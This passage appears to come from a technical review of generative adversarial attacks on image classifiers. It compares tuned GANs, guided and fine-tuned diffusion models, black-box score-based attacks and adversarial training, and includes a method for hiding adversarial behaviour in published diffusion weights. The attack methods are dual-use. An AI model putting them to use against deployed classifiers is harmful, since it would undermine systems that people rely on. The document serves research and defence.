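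Mechanical Turk workers then labelled the images made against one of the five classifiers, Kolter and Wong's. The images showed the intended digit 80% of the time, both for the untargeted attack and on average across the targeted attacks. For the untargeted attack on an undefended classifier, the figure was 90%.

The 80% that Dunn and colleagues call a success rate measures label validity, because they had already removed every image that f labelled correctly. It is higher than the same generator's label validity before tuning, but a little below the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported for latent search against the same classifier. Since tuning did not improve on search by this measure, the case for it has to rest on adaptation and on how little computation generation takes. The main evidence for adaptation is an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues repeatedly retrained a classifier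 on the generator's images and still found new ones that fooled it.

The second set of results is for ImageNet. The generator was BigGAN, then the leading GAN for photographs, and the target was ResNet-152, the most accurate pretrained classifier in the PyTorch library at the time. Within 40 gradient steps of untargeted tuning, the classifier got more than 99% of BigGAN's images wrong. Training BigGAN itself takes about 100,000 steps. Targeted attacks were harder, typically needing on the order of 100 steps before the classifier assigned more than 10% of the images to the chosen class, such as "slug" or "church". Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would assign 0.1% to it. Each step took about 100 times as long as on MNIST, but tuning needed about 100 times fewer steps, so the total computing time was similar.

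The 99% is a fooling rate, and nobody checked the labels of the ImageNet pictures. A generator can reach 99% by producing pictures that no longer look like their class, and the pictures' automatic quality score did fall sharply. The experiment does show that an attacker can redirect a large pretrained generator with very little training. There is much better evidence for the digits on how many of the resulting disagreements were errors by f.

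Sharif and colleagues had already trained a generator against a classifier, for a narrower purpose. They used a GAN to produce patterned eyeglasses that fool face recognition and don't depend on who wears them, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes how they collected a large set of pictures of real frames, which the discriminator learned to tell from generated ones. Generating only the eyeglasses avoids the labelling problem, because the face behind them is a real person's. Dunn and colleagues report that when Sharif and colleagues used a similar method to draw whole MNIST digits, it succeeded only 8.34% of the time, and far less often after digits that people would struggle to read were removed. *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial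 Net* (2019) also describes training a conditional GAN to make classifier-fooling images directly from random noise.

### Staying close to the original generator

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, tune a generator without a discriminator. They first train an ordinary class-conditional GAN with weights θ₀. They then copy its generator and tune the copy to reduce

α · L_a + β · L_d.

The first term, L_a, is the average of −log f(t | g(z, y; θ)), which falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong label t. The second is

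L_d = E‖g(z, y; θ₀) + ρ − g(z, y; θ)‖,

the average straight-line distance between the tuned generator's image and the original generator's image for the same z and y, with a little random noise ρ added to the original. On MNIST, α was 2 and β was 1.

The penalty discourages tuning from changing the image that each latent code produces. A code that produced a slanted 7 before tuning should produce nearly the same slanted 7 afterwards. This preserves the intended label if the original image was a clear 7 and the change is small. In the method of Dunn and colleagues, the discriminator evaluates the new image without comparing it with the old one, so the same code may come to produce a quite different 7 as long as it looks real.

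Dunn and colleagues object that the penalty gives the attack less freedom to evade a particular defence. They add that it doesn't guarantee the advantage of a perturbation attack either, since nothing ensures that an image lies within a set distance of a realistic one. They are right in principle, because their method lets the reachable set change in any direction that the discriminator accepts, while Wang and colleagues start from the old set and penalise every departure from it. With β set to 1, however, the penalty constrains the attack fairly loosely. Wang and colleagues show digits made from the same code for different wrong labels, and note that their shapes differ from the original's.

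They also compared tuning directly with latent search. All the attacks had white-box access. For latent search they used the method of Song and colleagues, again setting the weight on the auxiliary classifier's term to zero for MNIST. The table gives success rates against four MNIST networks adversarially trained on images from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that perturbs an image in many small steps. The first row shows PGD itself.

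| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.9% | 36.2% | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| Latent search | 84.6% | 80.7% | 87.8% | 44.5% |
| AT-GAN | 91.4% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 99.7% |

Wang and colleagues tested 44 classifiers in all, including those trained with other methods or on two more datasets. AT-GAN did better than latent search on 39 of them. The exceptions were three classifiers of clothing (from Fashion-MNIST) and two of celebrity faces.

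Training on perturbed images gave little protection against either kind of generator. On Model A, it cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 5.9% but AT-GAN's only from 98.7% to 91.4%, and the rate for latent search rose slightly, from 82.0% to 84.6%.

The gap between AT-GAN and latent search is harder to interpret. A failed latent search can always restart from a new code, so its rate of 84.6% presumably reflects how long Wang and colleagues let each search run, and a longer search might have closed much of the gap. They also assume that each image's intended label is its true one, without checking with human judges, a practice Dunn and colleagues criticise. The comparison is good evidence that a tuned generator yields more misclassified images for a given effort, but weak evidence that latent search could not have found the same failures. None of the 44 classifiers had trained on the output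 of either generator.

### Can the adversarial images match the real data?

Wang and colleagues also argue that, under ideal conditions, their adversarial images are as realistic and diverse as real data. Let p_data be the distribution of real images, p_g that of the original generator's images and p_a that of the tuned generator's. An ideally trained GAN has p_g = p_data. In Theorem 1, they state that if L_d stays below ε for every z and y, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_a‖p_g) goes to zero as ε does. This divergence is the average of log(p_a/p_g) over images drawn from p_a, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Together, these results would give p_a ≈ p_data.

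The proof has an error in the step from L_d < ε to the claim that the densities p_a and p_g differ by less than ε. L_d is a distance between two images, and images can be close together even when densities are not.

A one-dimensional example shows that moving every output only slightly can still produce a large divergence. Let the original generator produce numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with density 1. Divide the range into short intervals of length ε, and let the tuned generator squeeze the numbers in each interval into its first tenth. Every number moves by less than ε, but the density is now 10 in the first tenth of each interval and 0 in the rest, so the divergence is log 10 ≈ 2.3 however small ε is. An attack is rather similar, as it moves images from places where f is right to nearby places where f is wrong, which may be only a small part of the neighbourhood.

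The theorem also relies on a flawed lemma, that the divergence between densities within ε of each other goes to zero. The divergence is infinite if one density is zero somewhere the other is positive, even if the positive value is tiny. This case matters for generators because they typically turn about a hundred random numbers into hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so they can reach only a thin slice of image space. Two such slices can lie very close together and hardly overlap.

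A weaker claim holds if we ignore the noise ρ. When no image moves by more than ε, the Wasserstein distance between p_a and p_g is at most ε. This distance is the smallest average amount by which images must move to turn one distribution into the other, and pairing the images by latent code gives an average of at most ε. But this bound adds little to what L_d already measures.

The paper's results also count against the conclusion. The adversarially trained Model A in the table misclassifies 0.9% of real test images and 91.4% of AT-GAN's. These two rates of misclassified image-label pairs are enough to force the divergence of p_a from p_data to be at least about 4, well above the 2.3 of the squeezed numbers. Shrinking ε to zero would not help the attacker, because the tuned generator would become the original one again and fool f no more often than before.

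Wang and colleagues also pooled 5,000 real and 5,000 adversarial images and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar images near each other. The classes stayed apart when the adversarial images came from AT-GAN, as they do for real data, but mixed when the images came from the other attacks. This suggests that most of AT-GAN's images still resemble their class, but such a plot can't show that two distributions are equal.

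### Learning from images that already fool the classifier

Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, avoided the conflict between two losses by putting the attack into the training data, so they needed only one loss. They first trained a small network to 99.02% accuracy on MNIST. They then ran PGD on all 60,000 training images, with changes limited to an ℓ2 distance of 2, and fooled the network with 51,918 of them. They trained a class-conditional diffusion model from scratch on those altered images with their original labels. For example, an altered 3 that the network classifies as an 8 is still labeled as a 3 in the training set.

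The network gave 93.6% of the diffusion model's new images (100 per digit) a label other than the intended one, compared with 0.5% of images from an otherwise similar model trained on clean images. The diffusion model was trained without information about which wrong label each training image received. Even so, the network's mistakes on the new images closely matched its mistakes on the altered training images, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.98 depending on the digit. So the model had probably learned something specific about how PGD makes this network classify a 3 as an 8. But the correlation might be partly a coincidence, since any damage to an image would tend to produce the network's most common confusions.

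The diffusion model receives no gradient from f and is trained only to match the altered images, so it has no competing objectives. But it is limited by those images, each of which is a real digit plus a bounded perturbation. Its outputs are probably similar, new digits with PGD-like patterns on them. In a statistical comparison, the generated images were about as far from clean MNIST as the PGD images were, which fits this reading. A generator that trains against f directly can find new shapes that no perturbation of that size would produce. It can also adapt more easily to a retrained classifier, whereas Beerens and colleagues would have to attack the whole training set again and then train on the results.

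They also warn that someone who can tamper with part of a training set could cause the builders of an image generator to release an adversarial one unknowingly. When they replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the clean images with altered ones, the network's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced.

### Tuned diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Little recent work tunes a diffusion model's weights against a classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed list 18 diffusion attacks on image classifiers, face recognition and object detectors, published up to May 2026. They describe the diffusion model as frozen in 14 of them and as fine-tuned in only one. That attack doesn't tune the model's weights against the classifier.

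The exception is *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They start from a real photograph and tune a small set of extra weights so that Stable Diffusion reproduces it reliably, even when its latent code is disturbed. Then they hold the weights fixed and search for a latent code whose image fools a surrogate classifier. They use two stages because keeping the image close to the original conflicts with fooling classifiers. When they combined both aims in one objective and changed only the latent code, emphasizing likeness more gave images that were closer to the original but fooled fewer classifiers. The conflict that Dunn and colleagues measured therefore seems inherent in the problem, and an attacker who avoids tuning will face it too.

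Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, tune the generator against the classifier, and theirs is the recent method most similar to the 2019 attacks. They generate images of one class with Stable Diffusion v2, using a text prompt such as "Photo of a tench" (a fish), and change its weights so that Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, misclassifies the images. Sampling takes 20 steps, but only the last ten contribute to the update, because they reason that the early steps settle the picture's content and the late ones its details. The loss has no term for realism. Instead, whenever an update moves the weights more than a straight-line distance of 0.05 from the original ones, the method pulls them back to that limit.

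Beerens and Higham tuned a separate model for each of ten classes and generated 100 images per class. Inception-v3's average accuracy fell from 83% to 58%, but the drop varied widely between classes. Accuracy fell from 90% to 3% on the tench and from 98% to 28% on the English springer, a breed of dog. On the other eight classes it fell by 22 percentage points or less, and on the French horn only from 100% to 98%. Beerens and Higham suggest that some classes need larger changes to the weights, which might lower image quality. The method works very well for one or two classes, but it is still far from fooling the classifier reliably.

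Their scenario does show an advantage of tuning over latent search and guided sampling. The attack is in the weights, so someone could publish the altered model as an ordinary image generator. Users sampling from it normally would produce adversarial images without knowing it. Accuracy on most of the other classes stayed close to the original model's, which would make the change harder to notice. The clearest exception was the cassette player, where accuracy fell from 42% to 29% in the model tuned against the chain saw.

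*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tunes Stable Diffusion's weights, but separately for each picture. The reason is much the same as for GANs: a model that has learned the distribution of natural images may give too little probability to the images an attacker needs. The method adds a moderate amount of noise to a real photograph and has the model remove it. It then updates the weights to reduce a weighted sum of two terms, one that rises with a surrogate classifier's confidence in the right label and one that rises with the distance from the original photograph. After 100 updates, the tuned model generates the final image, with the surrogate's gradient also steering each denoising step.

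With white-box access, this attack fooled three classifiers with 99.0% to 99.9% of the images. DiffAttack, which searches the latent code of a frozen diffusion model, fooled the same three with 96.6% to 99.5%. Those rates leave little room for improvement, and the gains were clearer in transfer to other classifiers. Because the attack combines tuning with guidance, we can't tell from its lead over DiffAttack how much of the gain comes from the weights. It also gives up half of the original case for tuning, because every new image needs its own 100 updates. Tuning for a single image has a precedent in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (2023), which, according to Beerens and Higham, adjusts either the latent code or the weights.

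Such work is probably scarce partly because diffusion models can be adapted to a target with less computation. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, attack software agents that choose their actions from images, such as a simulated car with a front camera. They train a diffusion model once, on ordinary footage, and use the agent only during sampling, when the agent's estimates of each action's value steer the image towards one that leads it to choose badly. The same diffusion model then works against several agents without retraining.

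## The case for steering a fixed diffusion model during sampling

Tuning can make a generator produce images it would otherwise almost never produce, but it risks damaging what the generator has learned about real images. Guided sampling is meant to avoid that risk by leaving the diffusion model's weights unchanged and nudging each image during sampling towards one that the target classifier f misclassifies. Each nudge is small, and the model denoises the image after each one, so there are many chances to repair the damage. The model retains nothing from f, so an attacker can target a different classifier just by replacing f.

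Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, give another argument against searching a GAN's latent space. The generator is trained on random latent codes, not on codes that an attacker has shifted. The code also has few dimensions, so a shift can change the whole picture, including its class. Dai and colleagues overlook the penalty that Song and colleagues use to keep the code close to its random starting point. Still, a GAN generates the picture in a single pass, so no later step can correct a bad shift.

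### A single guided step

An ordinary denoising step turns the noisy image xₜ into a slightly cleaner one:

u = μ(xₜ, y, t) + σₜ · n.

Here μ is the network's prediction of the average cleaner image for the intended label y, n is fresh Gaussian noise, and σₜ sets how much of it the sampler adds at step t. AdvDiff then moves u towards a wrong label y′:

xₜ₋₁ = u + s · σₜ² · ∇ log f(y′ | u).

As before, s is the strength of the push, or guidance scale.

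The factor σₜ² comes from Bayes' rule. The attacker wants u to be likely under the ordinary step and likely to be labelled y′ by f. The log-probability of u under the ordinary step is −‖u − μ‖²/(2σₜ²) plus a constant. If log f(y′ | u) is roughly linear near μ, with gradient g, it adds g · (u − μ), up to a constant. The sum again describes a Gaussian, but its centre moves from μ to μ + σₜ²g. The classifier therefore has less influence when σₜ is small, as it usually is near the end of sampling.

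With exact calculations and s = 1, a finished image x would appear with a frequency proportional to

p(x | y) · f(y′ | x),

where p(x | y) is the model's ordinary distribution for class y. Draw-and-discard would give the same result if the attacker kept each image with probability f(y′ | x). Ideal guidance is therefore a shortcut to the mistakes that f already makes on the model's ordinary output, in their natural proportions, without the wasted draws. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the method.

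In practice the calculations are not exact, and the attacker has to find s by trial and error. Dai and colleagues used 0.5 on MNIST and 0.7 on ImageNet, and got noisy textures at 10. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) rescale the gradient to length 1 in *NatADiff*, so their values of s are much larger. In a small test with 50 images per setting, raising s from 20 to 200 increased the share that fooled ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, from 38% to 96%. They adjusted s by hand for each classifier, so a new target needs no retraining but may need new settings.

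### Why guidance often waits for the last steps

An ordinary classifier is not trained on noisy images, so its gradient in the early sampling steps gives little information about the final image. Dai and colleagues found guidance ineffective in those steps, and their settings appear to limit it to the last half of sampling on MNIST and the last fifth on ImageNet. They suggest training a separate classifier on noisy images, as standard classifier guidance does, but leave this to future work.

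An attack that starts in the last fifth of sampling can change little except fine detail, because the picture's contents and layout are mostly fixed by then.

Collins and colleagues start earlier by showing f an estimate of the finished image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · e) / √ᾱₜ.

Here e is the noise that the network predicts in xₜ, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values of the forward process up to step t. The estimate is cruder than a fully sampled image but contains far less noise than xₜ. Guidance with this estimate begins at step 700 of 1,000, counting down.

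### AdvDiff and its starting noise

AdvDiff also adjusts the noise from which sampling starts. After a complete pass, the program computes f's gradient on the finished image x₀ and changes the starting noise x_T by

x_T ← x_T + a · σ̄² · ∇ log f(y′ | x₀),

where a is a second guidance scale and σ̄² is the total variance of the added noise. It then samples again, for up to 10 rounds on MNIST and 5 on ImageNet.

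AdvDiff's update to the starting noise is a crude form of latent search. It applies the gradient for each final pixel directly to the corresponding pixel of the noise, instead of sending the gradient back through every sampling step. The derivation relies on a linear approximation around x_T = x₀, but x_T is pure noise and x₀ is a finished image, so the rule is better seen as a heuristic. This weakness may not matter much, because Dai and colleagues report that guidance during sampling already fools f most of the time and that extra rounds reduce image quality.

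On MNIST, AdvDiff fooled the small network LeNet-5 with 94.2% of its images, compared with 88.5% for Song and colleagues' latent search. On ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-50 with 99.8%, compared with 96.8% for latent search in BigGAN. These rates depend on how long each search was allowed to run. A user study gives better evidence that the diffusion model preserves the class. Twenty people each looked at 50 MNIST digits from each attack and marked those that seemed to show the wrong digit. They marked 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for latent search.

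AdvDiffuser, another attack from 2023, also changes the image during denoising, but it uses steps of PGD, the standard perturbation attack. Dai and colleagues argue that denoising removes much of what these steps add, so the steps have to be larger and damage the image more. In their tests, AdvDiffuser fooled ResNet-50 with 95.4% of its images, while a version of AdvDiff that also accepts any wrong label reached 99.5%. Dai and colleagues had to write their own implementation of AdvDiffuser, so this small gap is weak evidence that their guidance rule is better.

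### Putting the diffusion model inside a perturbation attack

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, reverse the arrangement. Their method, Diff-PGD, is a perturbation attack that starts from a real photograph and uses the diffusion model as a filter. Let D(x) be the image that results from adding a little noise to x and then denoising it. Each round updates x by

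x ← Π[x + η · sign(∇ L(f(D(x)), y))].

The loss L rises as f becomes less confident in the correct label y, η is the step size, and Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The gradient passes through both f and D, so the attack tends to produce changes that survive denoising.

The method produces two images. The perturbed image x stays within ε of the photograph, so it is an ordinary perturbation-based example. D(x) looks more natural and usually stays close to the photograph, though there is no formal limit on how far it can move.

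For their ImageNet tests, Xue and colleagues used ten rounds with η = 2/255 and ε = 16/255, and ran only 3 of 50 denoising steps in D. On 250 validation photographs, Diff-PGD reached a high success rate against ResNet-50 after more than five rounds. They then put a purifier in front of the classifier to remove perturbations by adding noise to each image and denoising it. Plain PGD still succeeded 35% of the time, D(x) 72% and x 88%. The high figure for x is expected, because the purifier does nearly the same thing as D and the attack had optimised x to fool f after passing through D.

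The approach also works on part of an image or on a printed patch. In one demonstration, a patch that began as a picture of a cat led the classifier to label a backpack as a Yorkshire terrier.

### Is the result only a perturbation?

Collins and colleagues argue that plain guidance, as in AdvDiff, often produces perturbation-based examples too, because tiny changes to almost any image can fool an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model pulls the image towards natural pictures of class y, while the classifier f pulls it towards the nearest image that it labels y′. The easiest way to satisfy both is a normal picture of y with a faint pattern on it. When they generated two images from the same starting point, one with guidance and one without, the images were almost identical.

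AdvDiff's own results support this. Dai and colleagues call its changes "imperceptible perturbations", and its images scored 0.96 on a measure of structural similarity to a reference image, where 1 means identical. Such an image still counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, but we learn little about f from it that we could not learn from a perturbation attack on a generated picture.

NatADiff is meant to produce visible changes. It builds on the observation that misclassified photographs often contain something associated with the wrong class. For example, a classifier that relies on the sea to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff therefore steers the picture towards the overlap between the true class and the wrong one.

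Suppose the true class is "burger" and the wrong one is "banana". At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise three times: as e₀ with no prompt, as e₁ with the prompt "burger", and as e₂ with the prompt "banana and burger". The sampler then uses

e = e₀ + 7.5 · [(1 − κ)(e₁ − e₀) + κ(e₂ − e₀)].

In the main experiments, κ was 0.2, so a fifth of the class guidance came from the prompt with both names. This part of the steering doesn't use f.

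NatADiff also adds a gradient from f, but modifies the process to make faint patterns less useful. It averages f's output over transformed copies of the estimated image, such as crops and rotations, because faint patterns often don't survive these changes. During part of sampling, it also repeatedly adds noise back and denoises again, which gives the diffusion model more chances to repair the image. If the attacker accepts any wrong label, NatADiff picks the class whose name is closest in meaning to that of the true class.

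Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 ImageNet pictures per experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across three classifiers and both ways of choosing the wrong class, 96.9% to 99.6% of NatADiff's pictures fooled the classifier that guided their generation. Plain guidance reached 92.6% to 99.9%, so NatADiff offers no clear advantage against a classifier whose gradients are available.

NatADiff also had the advantage against classifiers that did not guide the attack. When ResNet-50 guided the attack towards similar classes, eight other classifiers misclassified an average of 64% of NatADiff's pictures, compared with 39% for plain guidance. Some of these errors probably have nothing to do with the attack, because the same eight classifiers still misclassified between 26% and 38% of the pictures when guidance from ResNet-50 was very weak (s = 20). The comparison includes a baseline for real photographs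 but not for unguided Stable Diffusion pictures, which may be harder to classify than photographs.

Looking for mistakes where two classes overlap is also risky, because people may no longer agree on the label. When κ was larger, more pictures fooled the classifiers, but some contained both objects and others showed only the wrong one. At κ = 0.2, 22 people judged samples of 60 pictures from 148 easily recognised classes. They reported the true class 91% of the time, neither class 2% of the time, and the wrong class in the remaining 7%, where f may well have been right.

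### Steering with only the classifier's scores

All of these methods need gradients from f or a surrogate. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only the class probabilities that the target returns.

The attack starts from a real photograph and runs the last 5 of Stable Diffusion's 20 sampling steps backwards to find a noisy latent code. It then denoises the code through those five steps, changing it six times, once at the start and once after each step. Each change can use up to Q queries to f.

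Let S(x) be the logarithm of f's probability for the runner-up, which is the highest-scoring wrong label at that moment. The program estimates the gradient of S by trying random directions:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)]/η · uₖ.

Each uₖ is a random direction, η is a small distance, and q is the number of directions, here 30. Directions that help the runner-up get positive weights, and those that hurt it get negative weights. The program then shifts every coordinate of the latent code by a fixed amount, in the direction given by the sign of ĝ. With Q = 60, it can do this about twice per change. Of the six search methods Chen and colleagues tried, this one gave the lowest accuracies overall.

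By default, the diffusion model counteracts such changes because its prompt still names the original class. Chen and colleagues offer two remedies. Runner-up guidance uses one extra query per step to find the class that f currently ranks second, then guides the model towards that class as well as the original one. If f ranks "minibus" second for a photograph of a van, the model draws a slightly more minibus-like van, and the guidance changes if another label overtakes "minibus". Prompt search looks for a small change to the numerical form of the original prompt that raises S, using up to 61 extra queries per step.

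The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 classifiers, which averaged 89.4% accuracy on the unaltered photographs. The table shows accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Guidance | Maximum queries per image | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 21.3% |
| Runner-up, strength 1.5 | 365 | 14.6% |
| Prompt search | 665 | 15.4% |
| None | 720 | 12.1% |
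| Runner-up, strength 1.5 | 725 | 7.9% |
| Runner-up, strength 2.5 | 725 | 6.1% |

An accuracy of 6.1% means f mislabelled 93.9% of the pictures, including some that it already got wrong before the attack. The best attack that relied on a surrogate left accuracy at 17.7%. All of these figures depend on the true labels staying the same, which is less certain when the diffusion model draws features of another class.

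Runner-up guidance lowered accuracy by almost 7 percentage points with only five extra queries. Prompt search changes the pictures less but uses many more queries. With this search method, an attacker would do better to use those queries to search the latent code, since 720 queries without guidance left a lower accuracy than 665 with prompt search. For three of the other five search methods, prompt search left the lower accuracy.

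Most of the attack's strength comes from the changes to the latent code. In a separate test on ResNet-50, those changes alone reduced accuracy to 20.8%, compared with 67.9% for prompt search alone and 85.2% for runner-up guidance alone.

Access to f's scores also matters. A comparable attack that received only f's chosen label left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200. It did worse with more queries because it kept moving each image closer to the original, to the edge of the wrong class. Many of these images reverted to the correct label when saved with 8-bit colour values.

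### A larger latent search or a third kind of attack?

Mathematically, the two categories that Alotaibi and Ahmed keep apart, changes to the latent code and guidance by a classifier, are closer than the separation suggests. With g again standing for the gradient of log f(y′ | u), AdvDiff's guided step can be rewritten as

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ, y, t) + σₜ · (n + s · σₜ · g).

A guided step is an ordinary denoising step with different fresh noise. If we treat the starting noise and all the fresh noise as one long latent code, guided sampling is a search through that code, one piece at a time, without revising earlier pieces.

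Some samplers add no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the picture. If their steps are small enough, they can be run backwards, which is how Chen and colleagues find a latent code for a photograph. A guided picture from such a sampler therefore also corresponds to some starting noise, though possibly a very unlikely one.

The argument for a third kind of attack is that the noise it uses can be extremely unlikely. Stable Diffusion typically starts from 16,384 random numbers. Shifting each by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the whole vector by 0.1 × √16,384 = 12.8 standard deviations. A random draw lands that far out in a given direction about once in 10³⁷ tries. The same shift in a GAN's code of 100 numbers moves it by only 1 standard deviation, which happens about once in six tries. A steered diffusion model can therefore produce many pictures that unsteered sampling almost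 never would.

But this comes from the size of the code, not from guidance. A search over Stable Diffusion's starting noise can make equally improbable moves without guidance during sampling.

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They tested two versions of their attack with the same number of queries, one that changes only the latent code at the start and one that steers by making changes throughout sampling. With the same limit on each change, the start-only version left ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 34.5%, compared with 21.8% for the steered version. That comparison favours steering, which can use the full limit six times. When they raised the start-only version's limit by half, it left 20.9%, with similar image quality. A matching run of the steered version left 21.6% and took 10 seconds per image, compared with 47 for the start-only version. In this test, steering made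 the attack faster but did not fool the classifier more often. The result may not carry over to attacks that start from pure noise, where guidance has more steps to change the picture.

Changing the prompt is most likely to add something new, because it changes where the denoising steps pull the picture. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with points in two dimensions. When the attack changed only the latent code, denoising kept pulling the points back to their original class, and the attack fooled the classifier in 10 of 100 runs. With runner-up guidance added, it succeeded in all 100. On ImageNet, however, changes to the latent code accounted for most of the attack's success, probably because many tiny changes can add up across thousands of dimensions but not across two.

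Guided sampling also has much the same ideal goal as tuning. Suppose an attacker tunes a generator to make y′ likely under f, while penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its output from the original generator's. The best possible result is a distribution proportional to p(x | y) · f(y′ | x)^λ, where λ is the weight on fooling f. Ideal guidance with s = λ aims for the same distribution, but it computes the adjustment again for every picture, whereas tuning learns it once and stores it in the weights.

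Guided sampling therefore seems best described as a latent search through a very large code. The size of the code matters more to a defender than the name, because training f on a diffusion model's ordinary output would miss most of the pictures the model can produce when steered, even though steering never changes the model's weights.

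## Can a classifier be trained to resist these attacks?

The main reason to prefer a tuned generator is that adversarial training should work against a fixed generator and fail against a tuned one.

Let R(θ) be the reachable set of a generator with weights θ, and let E(f) be the set of all unrestricted adversarial examples for f. An attack that uses this generator can succeed only if

R(θ) ∩ E(f) ≠ ∅,

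meaning that the generator can draw at least one input that f gets wrong. Retraining turns f into a new classifier f′. This defeats latent search if R(θ) ∩ E(f′) is empty, even if f′ still makes many mistakes elsewhere. An attacker who tunes the generator can then look for new weights θ′ whose reachable set overlaps with E(f′).

### An invented example

Suppose that handwritten sevens differ only in slant and stroke width. People can read any 7 that leans up to 40° either way and has strokes 1 to 5 pixels wide. On a chart of slant against width, the readable sevens fill a rectangle of 80 × 4 = 320 units. The generator was trained on neat handwriting, so it draws only sevens that lean up to 15° either way and have strokes 2 to 3 pixels wide, which fill a smaller rectangle of 30 × 1 = 30 units.

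The classifier f misclassifies every 7 that leans more than 10° to the right, a region of 30 × 4 = 120 units. Five of these units lie within the generator's range, so a latent search soon finds some examples, and the defender retrains f on them. Suppose the new classifier f′ generalises a little and correctly classifies sevens that lean up to 18° if their strokes are 1.5 to 3.5 pixels wide. Retraining has corrected only 8 × 2 = 16 of the 120 units, but these include all five that the generator can produce, so the latent search now always fails.

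An attacker who tunes the generator might shift its range to sevens that lean 5° to 35° to the right. f′ is still wrong beyond 18°, which covers 17° of this 30° range. If the generator draws evenly from the range, 57% of its sevens fool f′. The defender can retrain again, and the attacker can then try thicker strokes.

This contest would end fairly soon, because the readable rectangle is only about eleven times the size of the generator's. Real digits vary in many more ways. With ten independent properties and a generator covering a quarter of the range of each, the readable digits would fill 4¹⁰ (about a million) blocks of the generator's size. A classifier that learns one block probably improves on others too, so the defender wouldn't need a million rounds, but it is hard to say how many.

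In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose reachable set is known exactly. A program takes the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates them by random amounts within set ranges. Stutz et al. used the dataset for a different purpose, but it would suit a test of this argument. An experimenter could give a generator half of the slants, retrain a classifier on its mistakes, and then test the classifier on the other half.

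### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the fixed generator has gaps, and the ideal generator that Song and colleagues describe has none. If a classifier were right on all of that generator's output, no unrestricted adversarial examples would remain, and tuning would not help the attacker. The advantage of tuning should therefore shrink as generators improve. Some advantage would remain under the broader definition that Dunn and colleagues use, because even the ideal generator could not produce images that are readable but unrealistic.

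The same reasoning applies to tuning. With, say, 5,000 steps of tuning, an attacker can reach many different weights from the pretrained generator, each with its own reachable set. If a defender made f correct on all of these sets combined, this kind of tuning would fail too. This would be harder because the combined set is much larger than R(θ), but nothing in the argument makes it impossible. It should be easier against Wang and colleagues' method, which penalises every departure from the original generator's images.

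An attacker with a fixed generator can also switch to another one. Training a second generator on the same data from a different random start would give a somewhat different reachable set, without using f. The pixel noise that Song and colleagues add also widens the set.

### Thirty rounds of retraining

Dunn and colleagues tested adversarial training against both kinds of attack on MNIST, using Madry and colleagues' classifier design. In each round of training against the tuned attack, they reset the GAN to its pretrained state and tuned it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps. They then generated 80,000 untargeted examples, added them to a pool of all the earlier ones, and trained the classifier on the pool until it gave almost every image the intended label.

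Tuning the generator raised the fooling rate above 80% in the first few rounds and again after 30 rounds. By then the pool held about 2.4 million generated images, and the classifier had learned to label nearly all of them as intended. The newly tuned generator was therefore presumably producing images unlike those from earlier rounds.

Dunn and colleagues used Song and colleagues' own code for the latent search. The search supplied a new batch of images at every training step, and the classifier learned to resist the attack within 300 steps.

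| | Tuned generator | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| Response to retraining | reset and tuned for 5,000 steps each round | new search at every classifier step |
| New examples | 80,000 per round | 64 per step, 19,200 in total |
| Classifier training | 30 passes through the whole pool each round, in batches of 128 | 300 steps, in batches of 64 |
| Result | fooling rate above 80%, even after 30 rounds | classifier soon resisted the attack |

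The two procedures differ in almost every way, but the difference in training favours Dunn and colleagues' conclusion. They say the classifier trained for hundreds of thousands of steps over the 30 rounds, although the procedure they describe, with 30 passes through the growing pool in each round, would take more than eight million. By either figure, the classifier trained far longer against the tuned generator than against latent search, and it still failed to resist the attacks.

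The labels are a bigger problem, because Dunn and colleagues report no human check of the images in these rounds. Some of the later successes may be digits that people would read differently from the intended label. If a generator ignored its intended label and drew one of the ten digits at random, a perfect classifier would disagree with the intended label 90% of the time, and no retraining could change that. A fooling rate above 80% is therefore possible, in principle, against a classifier that makes no mistakes.

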